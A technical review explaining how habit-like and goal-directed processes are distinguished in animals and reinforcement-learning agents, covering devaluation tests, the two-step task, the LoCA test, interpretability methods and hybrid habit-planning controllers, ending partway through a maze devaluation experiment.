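# Locating and auditing habit-like and goal-directed processes in AI systems

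## Habits, goal-directed actions and ways to locate them in a network

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press it because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Psychologists call this a goal-directed action. The press may instead have become a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers on its own, much as someone who has moved house may take the old route home while deep in conversation. As long as pressing still brings food and the rat still wants it, an observer can't tell the two apart by watching.

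The same question applies to artificial systems. A program that plays chess, moves a robot arm or answers questions may pick an action because training strengthened that response in similar situations, or because it computed where the action would lead. Researchers can inspect and alter such a system far more freely than a brain, so they can test whether the two kinds of processing occur in separate places and whether one can be removed without the other. The answer matters for safety because unwanted habits and unwanted goals need different remedies. A habit stays tied to the situations that trigger it, whereas a system pursuing an outcome may find another way to reach it when someone blocks the usual one.

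### The devaluation test

Psychologists separate habit from goal-directed action by making the outcome worthless and seeing whether the animal still works for it. Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe the standard procedure, called outcome devaluation. Experimenters train rats to press a lever for food, some briefly (for example, four daily sessions) and others at length (fifteen). Then, away from the lever, they make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rats eat it and injecting them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Finally, they bring back the lever but deliver no food, because a rat that got the food again could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and then even a habit would fade. Briefly trained rats press much less than before, while rats with long training keep pressing for food they no longer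 want.

A goal-directed action is one that the agent chooses for its expected outcome and stops taking when that outcome loses its value. A habit is an action that a situation triggers because the agent was reinforced for it or often repeated it there, and that the agent keeps taking after its outcome has lost its value.

Many experimenters also test whether the animal notices that the action no longer causes the outcome. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) delivered a free sweet drink every 20 seconds but restarted the clock whenever a mouse pressed the lever, so pressing only delayed the next drink. Mice with two days on the final training schedule pressed less, while those with seven days kept pressing and earned fewer rewards. The groups differed in the same way when the experimenters let the mice fill up on the flavour they had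 been working for.

An animal that ignores devaluation may have a habit, but Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that it may instead be confused, forgetful, or unable to connect what it knows about the outcome with what it now wants. Its behaviour then looks habitual but comes from a faulty goal-directed process. The devaluation may also have failed. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained 107 students for one day or three, then turned one of two money rewards into a loss. Longer training made no difference to how habitual the students looked. Most adjusted their responses, and those who looked habitual tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had been less effective, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. Habit-like responding also depended on how effective the devaluation was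 in the team's reanalysis of two earlier experiments, which had devalued snacks by letting people eat their fill.

The same warning applies to machines. Developers usually freeze a network's weights after training, so information about a changed reward can reach the network only through its inputs or its working memory. If that information never reaches the network, failing a devaluation test is weak evidence of a habit. A process that is fast, learned and unresponsive to the current goal is at most habit-like if nobody has put it through a devaluation test.

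### Stored values and computed values

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, expresses the distinction between habits and goal-directed actions mathematically. A model-free agent stores a value for each action and picks the action with the highest value, while a model-based agent calculates these values from a model of what its actions lead to. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives both methods from one consistency condition, which explains why they arrive at the same behaviour in an environment that does not change.

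The most common model-free rule, Q-learning, adjusts a stored value after every action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and Q(s,a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes a in s. The agent then receives reward r and reaches state s′, where a′ stands for the available actions and "max" selects the most valuable one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square bracket is the prediction error, which is the difference between the outcome and the agent's stored estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

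The model-based value is a sum over the states that might follow:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[R + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

P(s′|s,a) is the probability, according to the agent's model, that action a in state s leads to s′, and R is the reward the model assigns to that step. The agent computes the values on the right-hand side by applying the same formula to the next states, then to the states after those, until it reaches a terminal state or stops searching early.

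Take a rat whose press puts a pellet in the tray with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the tray empty. The press itself earns nothing, eating a pellet is worth 10, an empty tray is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. Instead of pressing, the rat could groom itself, which is worth 1. The model-based value of pressing is

0.8 × [0 + 0.9 × 10] + 0.2 × [0 + 0.9 × 0] = 7.2

With enough practice, a model-free learner reaches roughly the same value of 7.2 by averaging over rewarded and unrewarded presses, so the rat presses in either case.

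The rat then eats some pellets in another cage and falls ill, so a pellet's worth drops from 10 to 0. Replacing 10 with 0 in the model-based calculation reduces the value of pressing to 0, and the rat prefers grooming before it has touched the lever again. The stored value is still 7.2, because the update changes the value of pressing only after a press. Even if the illness has lowered the stored value of eating, that change cannot affect the value of pressing until the rat next presses the lever. With α at 0.1, the first press that brings no food lowers the value to 7.2 + 0.1 × (0 − 7.2) = 6.48, and it takes 19 such presses to get below 1. A rat that the pellets had not made ill would slow down in the same way, since the test delivers no food to either group, so experimenters compare the two groups. As Drummond and Niv explain, a model-free learner cannot subtract the pellet's share of the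 value, because it has stored only the total.

Calculating values afresh takes a lot of computation because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. With four possible actions at each step, there are more than a million ten-step sequences. In Jensen's simulations of an agent crossing a small grid, the model-based learner needed fewer attempts to find a good route but much more computing time per attempt.

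An agent can also pass a devaluation test with less computation, for example by using a successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. The agent multiplies these numbers by the current rewards to get a value. In the example, the number that links the lever to a full tray is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the value is 7.2 when the reward is 10 and 0 when the reward is 0. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, note that such an agent adjusts quickly when a reward changes and slowly when its actions start to have different consequences. If somebody disconnects the lever, the 0.72 is out of date and the agent has to relearn it.

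An AI system that responds to devaluation is doing more than looking up stored action values, but it may not be planning. Planning means forming possible future actions, evaluating their consequences and using the results to guide the present choice. The training method does not determine whether a system plans, because model-free updates may produce a network that carries out a model-based computation each time it runs.

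### Separate systems, a spectrum, or repetition

Whether to expect two separable parts in a network depends on how habitual and goal-directed control relate, and researchers who study animals disagree about that.

Drummond and Niv set out the best-known account, in which the brain runs both algorithms in largely parallel circuits. The brain then needs a way to determine which one controls the action, which is called arbitration. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues propose that each system supplies a value and a measure of its certainty, and that the system with the more certain value controls the action. Stored values become more certain with practice, while computed values become less certain the further ahead the system has to look. An experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues fits this rather well. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. When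 tested with full stomachs, they kept pressing the lever, which was two steps from the food, but pulled the chain, which was one step away, much less.

The main evidence for separate systems comes from lesion studies. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, respond to devaluation again after long training, while rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, towards the front, stop responding to it after moderate training. Manusky and colleagues reproduced the striatal result without destroying tissue. They let mice form the habit, then used a drug to silence the dorsolateral striatum during the test. The mice regained sensitivity to devaluation and to the reversed rule about free drinks.

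I would be tempting to conclude that each region houses one of the systems.

 

Balleine and Dezfouli caution against inferring a brain region's role from what changes when it is removed or silenced. A rat without its prelimbic cortex may be bad at retrieving what it learned, or at acting on it, without becoming more habitual. And because habits run faster than deliberation, silencing the region behind them may give the slower process time to finish. The same doubts apply when removing part of a network changes its behavior.

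Recordings from single neurons show a less clear separation between the two strategies than the lesions do. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex and striatum* reports on 661 neurons in two macaques playing the two-step task, a choice game designed to distinguish the strategies. In the anterior cingulate cortex, the area with the strongest signals, 30% of neurons carried the model-based value alone and 18% carried both values. The model-based label is itself uncertain, because a sophisticated model-free learner that tracks hidden features of the task can produce similar signals.

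Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) propose in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* that the two processes are ends of a spectrum. In their account, a person simulates the future for k steps, adds up the discounted rewards along the way, and then adds a stored value for everything beyond that point, discounted by γ to the power k. The choice is purely habitual when k is 0 and pure planning when k is very large. They had 30 people play about 400 rounds of a three-stage game in which a planner, a habitual player and someone who plans one step and then relies on stored values would each repeat their opening choice in a different pattern. Half the players had 2 seconds for each response and half had 700 milliseconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and planning that ended in stored values best fit the opening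 choices, with no purely habitual component. The hurried group relied more on the stored values.

Game-playing programs often work this way, searching some moves ahead and then scoring the positions they reach with a learned evaluation. This makes the two processes hard to separate. If the planner uses the stored values, deleting them also damages the planner, so that damage is not evidence against two distinct computations.

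In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig reject the idea that habits contain values. In their model, taking an action in a situation strengthens the habit of doing so, whatever the outcome, and this is enough to reproduce insensitivity to devaluation. Model-free and model-based learning would then both count as goal-directed, since both choose actions by expected reward. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that has two options. Option A gives a reward half the time and B never does, until the odds swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part soon assigns B a higher value, but the habit part keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B often enough to form a new habit. They also argue that this arrangement explains why brain studies find model-free and model-based signals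 in overlapping places, while lesions separate habits from goal-directed actions fairly cleanly.

Some direct evidence now supports learning by repetition. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine release in the tail of the striatum followed the movement and shrank as the movement became more predictable from the sound. It did not respond to rewards that were larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers stimulated this release, the mice became more likely to repeat the action they had just taken in response to that sound. This signal could not teach the task alone, because repetition does not favour the correct side, but alongside reward learning it stabilised what the mice had learned. In people, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues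 (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, found that habit strength rose with how often participants had made a choice, and that these repetition-based habits were largely unrelated to value-based measures of habit.

The disagreement affects what to search for in a network. Someone who thinks habits are stored values will look for an internal estimate of reward and will miss a response that training strengthened by repetition alone. Systems trained to imitate examples could plausibly have such responses, since their training uses no reward.

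### Methods for looking inside a network

Researchers study artificial networks much as neuroscientists study brains, by recording, lesioning and stimulating them, but in an artificial network they can record every unit and reverse every lesion. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. Components here are the things researchers intervene on, including directions, sets of weights, whole modules and attention heads, which move information between positions in a language model's text.

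A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations, such as where an agent will move five steps later. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form, though the network may not use it. A powerful probe may even compute the answer itself from traces of the input, so it is sensible to train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

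**Ablation** removes a component, or sets its activity to zero, to see what the network can no longer do. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion and has some of the same problems. If the later layers never received a zero from that component in training, the whole network may misbehave for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Replacing the activity with its average over many inputs is less disruptive. Ablation can also understate a component's role when another component compensates for its loss.

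**Activation patching** uses two runs that differ in one respect. Suppose an agent goes left when the food is on the left and right when it is on the right. Researchers run it with the food on the left, but replace the activity at one component with the activity from the other run. If the agent now goes right, that component carried information that determines the direction. If the agent still goes left, the information may also travel by a second, unpatched path.

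**Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations while the network runs. A common way to find the direction is to average the activations in each of two conditions and take the difference. Steering can show that adding a direction is enough to change behaviour, and how much behaviour changes as more of it is added. However, adding too much may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

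Finally, a **sparse autoencoder** helps when researchers do not know in advance what to look for. It is a second network, which learns to rewrite each list of activations x as a combination of a few patterns out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the use of many directions at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given input. Researchers then give each direction a tentative label based on the inputs that activate it, and test the label by ablating or steering the direction. The reconstruction always loses some information, and a dictionary of a different size may divide the same activity differently.

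### Readable, used, removable

People who say they have "found the planner" in a network can mean several things. The weakest is that information about a plan is readable from the network's activations. For example, a probe might recover the maze agent's next five moves. But an agent that reacts to each square as it reaches it could produce the same result if the maze's layout makes its reactions predictable.

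To show that the agent uses the information, researchers have to change it and see the choice change to match. If they replace the internal trace of a left-hand route with that of a right-hand route, the agent should go right, and a random change of the same size should not have this effect. Even then, the trace might be a decision the agent has already made but not yet acted on. To show planning, researchers also need evidence that the agent represents the consequences of its options and that changing those consequences changes its choice.

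A still stronger claim is that a process is removable, meaning that one can disable it and leave the other working. A network may use a process that cannot be removed this way. Both processes may depend on the same perception of the maze, or the planner may rely on stored values in the way Keramati and colleagues describe, so that no ablation disables one and spares the other. A single ablation that disables planning and spares the habit is also weak evidence, because planning may just be more fragile and fail first under any damage. Researchers therefore also want an ablation that disables the habit and spares planning. The two results together are called a double dissociation.

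A component can meet all of these standards without sustaining a habit in the strict sense. Testing for a habit requires devaluing the outcome and comparing the intact system with one that lacks the component, as Manusky and colleagues did when they silenced part of the striatum in overtrained mice. The component was sustaining a habit if the intact system keeps performing the action for the devalued outcome, while the altered system stops but still works for outcomes that have kept their value.

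## Recurrent agents on the two-step task

A devaluation test works only once for each outcome, because an animal that has learned to dislike a food can't easily go back to wanting it. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game that allows a similar test on every round. Seventeen people played about 200 rounds each in a brain scanner. The player first chose between two options, A and B. Option A led to one screen (call it red) 70% of the time and to another (blue) 30% of the time, and option B had the reverse odds. Each screen offered two further options, and the one the player picked either paid money or did not. The odds of reaching each screen never changed, and the players knew this. The chance of winning from each of the four final options drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep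 learning.

The drift changes what each screen is worth, much as illness changes what food is worth to a rat. The two-step task is a looser test than devaluation, though, because the player keeps getting feedback and money stays valuable throughout. It can distinguish model-free from model-based choice, but it can't show that a choice is a habit in the strict sense.

### One surprising win

Suppose each screen has only one option, every stored value starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.4. The player chooses A, makes the rare transition to the blue screen, and wins.

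The simplest model-free learner credits the win to the choice that came before it. The value of A rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7 and the value of B stays at 0.5, so the learner chooses A again.

A model-based learner credits the win to the blue screen, whose value rises to 0.7 while red stays at 0.5. It then works out where each option leads:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

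When an agent chooses A, which usually leads to the red screen, but reaches the blue screen and wins, a model-free learner chooses A again. A model-based learner switches to B because B is more likely to lead to blue. If the win had come on the red screen, both learners would have chosen A again. After A leads to a loss on the blue screen, the model-free learner abandons A, while the model-based learner stays with A because A usually avoids blue.

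Researchers therefore count how often a player repeats the first choice after each combination of win or loss with common or rare transition. For the model-free learner only winning matters, whereas for the model-based learner the effect of winning depends on the transition. Daw and colleagues found both patterns in their players, and described them with a weighted average:

Q = w·Q_MB + (1 − w)·Q_MF

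Q_MB is the computed value of a first choice and Q_MF is the stored value. The weight w runs from 0 for a purely model-free player to 1 for a purely model-based one. In the example, a player with w = 0.5 values A at 0.63 and B at 0.57, so the player leans towards repeating A. When w is above about 0.71, the player leans towards B. The median w in the experiment was 0.39.

Researchers still use this measure. For example, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of people with alcohol use disorder, reports an average w of 0.63. In the study's simulations of players with known weights, the weights estimated from the players' choices correlated with the true weights at 0.82. So w summarizes someone's choices fairly reliably, provided the equation describes how they choose.

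### A frozen network that keeps learning

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, gave a version of this game to a recurrent network of 48 units. The network feeds some of its activity at each step into the next, which gives it a working memory. At each step it received its last action, its last reward and the current state of the game. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the screen with the higher rate changed at random between episodes of about ten rounds. The chances of reaching each screen stayed at 75% and 25% throughout.

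The team trained the network with advantage actor-critic, a model-free method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. They then froze the weights and tested the network. Its choices matched the model-based pattern. It tended to switch after a win that followed a rare transition. When the team withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance.

The agent learns through two algorithms. Actor-critic training sets the network's weights slowly, over thousands of episodes, and they stay fixed afterwards. The second algorithm runs in the network's activity. On each round, the fixed weights combine the latest action, screen and reward with what the network already holds in memory to determine the next choice. This algorithm can learn in ways the first does not. In another of the team's experiments, a network with fixed weights chose between two options whose odds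 changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. It adjusted faster in the volatile episodes, even though the training algorithm's learning rate was by then zero.

The model-based pattern in the network's choices does not show that it was planning, though, and Wang and colleagues suspected that it was doing something simpler.

### Strategies that pass for planning

Their suspicion came from *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015), which simulated several agents on a simplified task. Each screen had one option, and common transitions happened 80% of the time. Every 50 rounds, each screen's chance of paying out switched between 80% and 20%.

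One of these agents uses the last reward as a cue. It learns four fixed responses: after a win on red choose A, after a win on blue choose B, after a loss on red choose B, and after a loss on blue choose A. In the worked example, the win on blue makes it choose B, as a planner would. It does this without predicting where B leads, because it has learned over many rounds that B tends to be rewarded after a win on blue.

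A more sophisticated agent estimates which screen is currently the good one. If its estimated probability that blue is good starts at 0.5, a single win on blue raises it to 0.8. The estimate also accounts for earlier rounds and the possibility that the screens have just swapped. The agent then applies a fixed rule, choosing A when red is probably good and B when blue is. Akam and colleagues call this the latent-state strategy, and with well-chosen settings it won about as often as the model-based agent.

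A model-free learner can produce the model-based pattern on the simplified task. When a learner strongly prefers A, it is usually because A is currently the correct choice, and when A is correct, wins tend to follow common transitions and losses rare ones. The learner then repeats A because it already preferred A, but the count of repeated choices makes it look as though the transition mattered. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the choice was correct removed this false signal.

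The objection is probably not very serious for most experiments on people. Akam and colleagues point out that the players know how the game works and play only about 200 rounds, which gives them little chance to discover the shortcuts. The original game's noisy rewards also give them only weak evidence for these shortcuts. In the simulations, model-based and simple model-free agents both won about 56% of rounds on the original game, against 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* likewise found by simulation that planning brings no advantage on that game. On the simplified version, the model-based agent won 65% and the simple model-free agent 59%, so planning did improve results there, but so did shortcuts that imitate it.

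Wang's network was much more exposed to the problem because it trained on a great many episodes with clear rewards and transition probabilities that never changed. A fixed rule works under those conditions.

The cue-based agent can be distinguished from a planner because it responds only to the last round, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier ones. The latent-state agent is harder to distinguish. Akam and colleagues could do so by fitting the latent-state and planning models to its choices, but they had 100,000 simulated rounds per agent and the difference in fit was small.

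A better remedy is to swap the transitions occasionally, so that A begins to lead mostly to blue. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses this design. After a swap, a win on blue no longer favors the same next choice as before, but a model-based learner can adapt by updating its transition probabilities. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* uses a version in which a cue announces each swap. Passing such a test is stronger evidence that an agent has a model of the transitions, although a network with enough memory could in principle learn a larger set of rules that also covers the swaps.

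Conversely, a player who plans whole sequences of actions in advance may look model-free. Akam and colleagues mention this possibility, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* focuses on it.

### Changing one reward and watching the rest

The two-step task has only one step between the first choice and the screen. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test for larger environments, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), that measures how far a change in one place spreads through an agent's behaviour.

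The environment has two end points on opposite sides. T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2, so a patient agent should head for T1 from almost anywhere. The researchers train the agent until it stops improving. They then cut the reward at T1 to 1 and expose the agent to this change only from starting points close to T1, behind a one-way passage that keeps it there. After that, they train it in the whole environment and regularly test it from the middle. An agent that plans with an accurate model should head for T2 on the first test, because its model already includes the new reward and the route to T2. A model-free agent must first relearn the values along the route.

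The score, called regret, adds up the failures:

regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ)·Δ

Here fᵢ is the share of trips in the i-th test that reach T2 in time, and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If an agent is tested every 1,000 steps and succeeds on none of its trips in the first test, half in the second, and all in every later test, its regret is 1,000 + 500 = 1,500.

The first of these tests is the closest thing here to outcome devaluation, since the agent has learned about the new reward but has not yet tried the old route again. On a small grid, a planner with a complete model had a regret of zero, even when the researchers made it learn ten times more slowly. Two model-free methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of about 15,000 and 40,000. Having a model did not guarantee low regret. Another agent's model predicted where it would be five steps later if it behaved as usual, which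 is of little use once the agent needs to behave differently. That agent had a regret of about 35,000.

The same weakness may explain the result for MuZero, which plans by searching through a model it has learned. On a task where a weak car has to climb a hill or come to rest at the bottom, MuZero's best regret was about 2,200, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free method. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but still fell well short of the ideal. Van Seijen and colleagues suggest that MuZero adapts less well because parts of it are tied to its past behaviour, such as the stored values it uses to cut its search short.

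Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, found that two more agents that learn models, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly. PlaNet uses its model to search for a good sequence of actions each time it acts. DreamerV2 uses its model to train a policy and then acts on that policy without searching, so it can have a model and still choose actions from what it learned in training.

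These results describe agents from several years ago, and researchers have since worked on the problem. It is difficult partly because an agent keeps training its model on old records, which still show the old reward. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a memory that discards outdated records near the change. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead divides the environment among several models, so the agent can update one without disturbing the others, and reports that the resulting agents adapt.

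Behaviour is thus an unreliable guide to whether an agent plans. Wang's network may have behaved like a planner without planning. MuZero and PlaNet do search through a learned model, but they can fail the LoCA test, which an ideal planner would pass. Failing it is therefore poor evidence that an agent has no planning component.

### Inside the small networks

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, proposed that the activity of networks like Wang's represents a belief about which task the agent is facing. They compared an ordinary recurrent agent with one whose memory they wiped between episodes. After the first episode, they told the second agent which task it was in. On a choice between two levers and on a corridor with a goal at one end, the two agents learned and behaved alike. This suggests that the ordinary agent carried little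 between episodes besides the identity of the task. The evidence is indirect because two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

Alver and Precup add that Wang's result should be expected, since updating such a belief correctly requires knowledge of the transitions and rewards. This is a fair partial defence of the network, which may contain something like a model. But using a model to work out which screen is good differs from using it to compare the consequences of A and B.

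Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, looked more closely at how such an agent updates its preferences. They developed their method on networks of one to four units, trained to predict the choices of individual animals. With so few units, they could plot everything the network does. The main plot shows the current preference for A over B on one axis and the change in that preference after each kind of round on the other.

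Different strategies produce different shapes on this plot. An agent that learns from prediction errors updates most after a surprising win. A Bayesian agent, which updates a belief about which screen is good, barely changes that belief when it is nearly certain. With payout odds of 80% and 20%, for example, a win on blue lowers its belief that red is good from 0.99 to only 0.96, but would lower a belief of 0.5 to 0.2.

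Ji-An and colleagues then trained a recurrent agent of Wang's type to win as much as possible on a two-step task and plotted its updates in the same way. The plot resembled that of a Bayesian agent tracking a single number, not those of the model-based learners. The Bayesian agent uses the latent-state strategy that Akam and colleagues had warned about. The match was imperfect because the recurrent agent's updates also depended slightly on how it had arrived at its current preference. Earlier in training, its activity had matched none of the known strategies.

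In the previous section's terms, the agent's fixed response to each belief is at most habit-like. The agent reacts when the reward moves, but these experiments never made the reward worthless. If the agent began losing points for winning, a frozen network like this would presumably keep steering towards the screen that had last been rewarded, unless its training had included such reversals.

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) describes a network that appears to plan but uses neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The network is a transformer, the type used in language models, and was trained to find rewards in unfamiliar grids and mazes from a record of earlier exploration. After seeing only a roundabout route to a reward on a grid, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices. Fang and Rajan found that it did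 part of the computation while reading the record, stored the intermediate results in its memory, and retrieved them when it had to choose.

Larger recurrent agents are harder to analyse. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers can't feed a recurrent agent arbitrary inputs, because its activity only makes sense over a coherent stretch of experience. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) combines behavioural tests with readings of network activity in agents that forage among predators, and finds planning-like behaviour in agents trained without an explicit model. Model-free training can produce a planner, despite the mixed results on small tasks. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found one in a puzzle-solving network by changing its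 internal plans and watching its moves change.

### One number can do the work of two systems

It is tempting to read w as the relative strength of two parts of the player. A little algebra shows why that doesn't follow. Ji-An and colleagues describe versions of the two strategies that each keep track of one number. Let c be +1 if the agent chose A and −1 if it chose B. Let s be +1 if it reached red and −1 if it reached blue, and let r be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model-free number m and the model-based number v then change as follows:

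m ← (1 − α)m + α·r·c

v ← (1 − α)v + α·r·s

The model-free preference for A is m. The model-based preference is 0.4v, because A leads to red 70% of the time and to blue 30%. The weighted average of the two preferences is n = (1 − w)m + 0.4w·v. If both strategies learn at the same rate α, substituting the two updates gives

n ← (1 − α)n + α·r·[(1 − w)c + 0.4w·s]

An agent that stores only n makes the same choices as the two-system agent on every round, for any value of w. After a win on blue that followed A, the bracket equals 1 − 1.4w, so the agent moves towards B when w is above 0.71, as in the worked example. Yet this agent has no stored model-free value to delete and no planner to disable. If the two strategies learn at different rates, the agent needs two numbers, but even then a network can spread both across all its units.

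The equation for w may not be the best description of how people choose. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) had a language model propose and refine formulas for the choices of 548 players. They compared models using a measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower scores are better. On players held out from the search, the resulting models scored about 221, against 255 for a simplified version of the weighted average. Kwon and colleagues also warn that a formula can fit choices well and still misdescribe the process behind them.

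The brain scans by Daw and colleagues give a further reason for caution, because the model-free and model-based patterns in players' choices did not correspond to two separate regions in the scan. The researchers expected the ventral striatum, a region associated with model-free learning, to carry a purely model-free prediction error. Instead, its signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, and was more model-based in players whose choices were more model-based. Separate groups of cells may still have been at work there, since a scanner averages over a great many neurons.

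Behaviour can rule out some strategies. Once the analysis corrects for starting preferences, a learner that only credits its last choice can't keep switching after wins that follow a rare transition. An agent with one fixed response to each of the four possible outcomes of the last round fails when the transitions swap. This narrows down what to look for inside the network. For an agent like Wang's, activation patching between an episode in which red was good and one in which blue was good could locate the belief that guides its choice. To find a planner, researchers would have to change what the network represents about where A and B lead, without changing its belief about which colour is good, and see whether its choice reverses.

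## Controllers built with a habit part and a planning part

A network like Wang's has no labelled parts, so researchers must first establish whether it contains a planner. Other agents, including some robots, have a habit part and a planning part that their designers built and named, which makes the parts easy to find. But the names only reflect what the designers intended, and the two parts often share components or learn from each other.

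Fard and Trappenberg (2017), in *A Novel Model for Arbitration between Planning and Habitual Control Systems*, built one of the simplest of these controllers, for a simulated two-joint arm that has to reach a target. The habit network learns by model-free reinforcement learning and maps the positions of the arm and the target directly to a movement. The planning network learns which movement takes the arm from one position to another, and outputs the movement that should take it to the target. A fixed rule switches between them. The habit network controls the first two steps of each attempt, then keeps control as long as its latest reward prediction error is below a threshold.

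Either network can run alone, and Fard and Trappenberg compared each one alone with the two combined. When they hid the arm from view, the agent with internal models could still reach the target, because another network predicted where each movement would leave the arm. The habit network alone could not. The two networks are not fully separate, since both train on one memory of past movements and so each learns from what the other did. The labels "habit" and "planning" also fit only loosely, because the habit network receives the target's position and can respond to a new goal, while the planning network produces its movement in one pass without comparing alternatives.

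### One intention, computed in two ways

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, join the two parts much more closely. Their agent is a simulated robot that navigates a T-shaped maze using a camera. At each step it computes an "intention" of four numbers, which a policy network turns into a movement. Each number has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the agent is about that number.

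The habitual intention depends only on what the agent sees now and has recently seen. A recurrent network computes it in one pass and takes no goal as input. The intention is a prior, the distribution the agent starts from before it takes the goal into account.

The agent has to search for the goal-directed intention, which is the corresponding posterior. It receives an image of the place it should reach. A decoder network predicts, from any intention, what the agent sees now and what it will see later. The agent tries 256 candidate intentions, keeps the 32 best, draws new candidates from around those, and repeats this up to 16 times. This fits the definition of planning fairly well because the agent evaluates intentions by their predicted consequences, although it predicts only a single future view and no steps in between.

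The best candidate is the one with the lowest value of

prediction error + β·D

The prediction error measures how badly the decoder's two predictions match the current view and the goal image. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the goal-directed intention departs from the habitual one, and β, which is 0.1 here, sets how much that matters. For each of the four numbers, with p for the habitual intention and q for the goal-directed one,

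D = ln(σp/σq) + [(μq − μp)² + σq²]/(2σp²) − 1/2

D is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as their means move apart.

The same term creates the habit during training. The agent trains on stored experience, in which it already knows what it saw later, so a network can compute the goal-directed intention directly from an earlier view and a later one. Reinforcement learning then improves the movements that follow from this intention. It never trains the habit's movements directly, but Han and colleagues show that

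habit's loss ≤ goal-directed loss + D

where a lower loss means a higher probability of making the best movement. Training reduces the right-hand side, which puts a lower ceiling on the habit's loss. The habit therefore improves by staying close to the goal-directed intention.

To act, the agent averages the two intentions and gives more weight to the more certain one:

z = (wp·zp + wq·zq)/(wp + wq), with w = 1/σ²

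Suppose an intention of −1 takes the agent left and +1 takes it right. The habit favours left, while the goal is on the right and the goal-directed intention has a σ of 0.2. Early in training the habit is vague, with a σ of 0.4. The habit's weight is then 6.25 and the goal-directed intention's is 25, so the average is 0.6 and the agent goes right. After long training the habit's σ might be 0.1. Its weight is then 100, so the average is −0.6 and the agent goes left. The habit's share of the total weight has risen from 20% to 80%.

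The habit affects the agent's choice in other ways besides the average. As the habit's σ shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1 in this example, D rises from about 13 to about 201, so the search itself favours intentions closer to the habit. To save effort, the agent also ends the search once the σ of the combined intention averages 0.05 or less across the four numbers, so a sufficiently precise habit stops the planning after one round.

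### Devaluing an exit

In the main experiment, the left exit of the maze gave a reward of 1,000 and the right exit 500. The agents explored at random for 100,000 steps and then learned to go left. With practice, the habit's share of the weight grew and the search needed fewer rounds.

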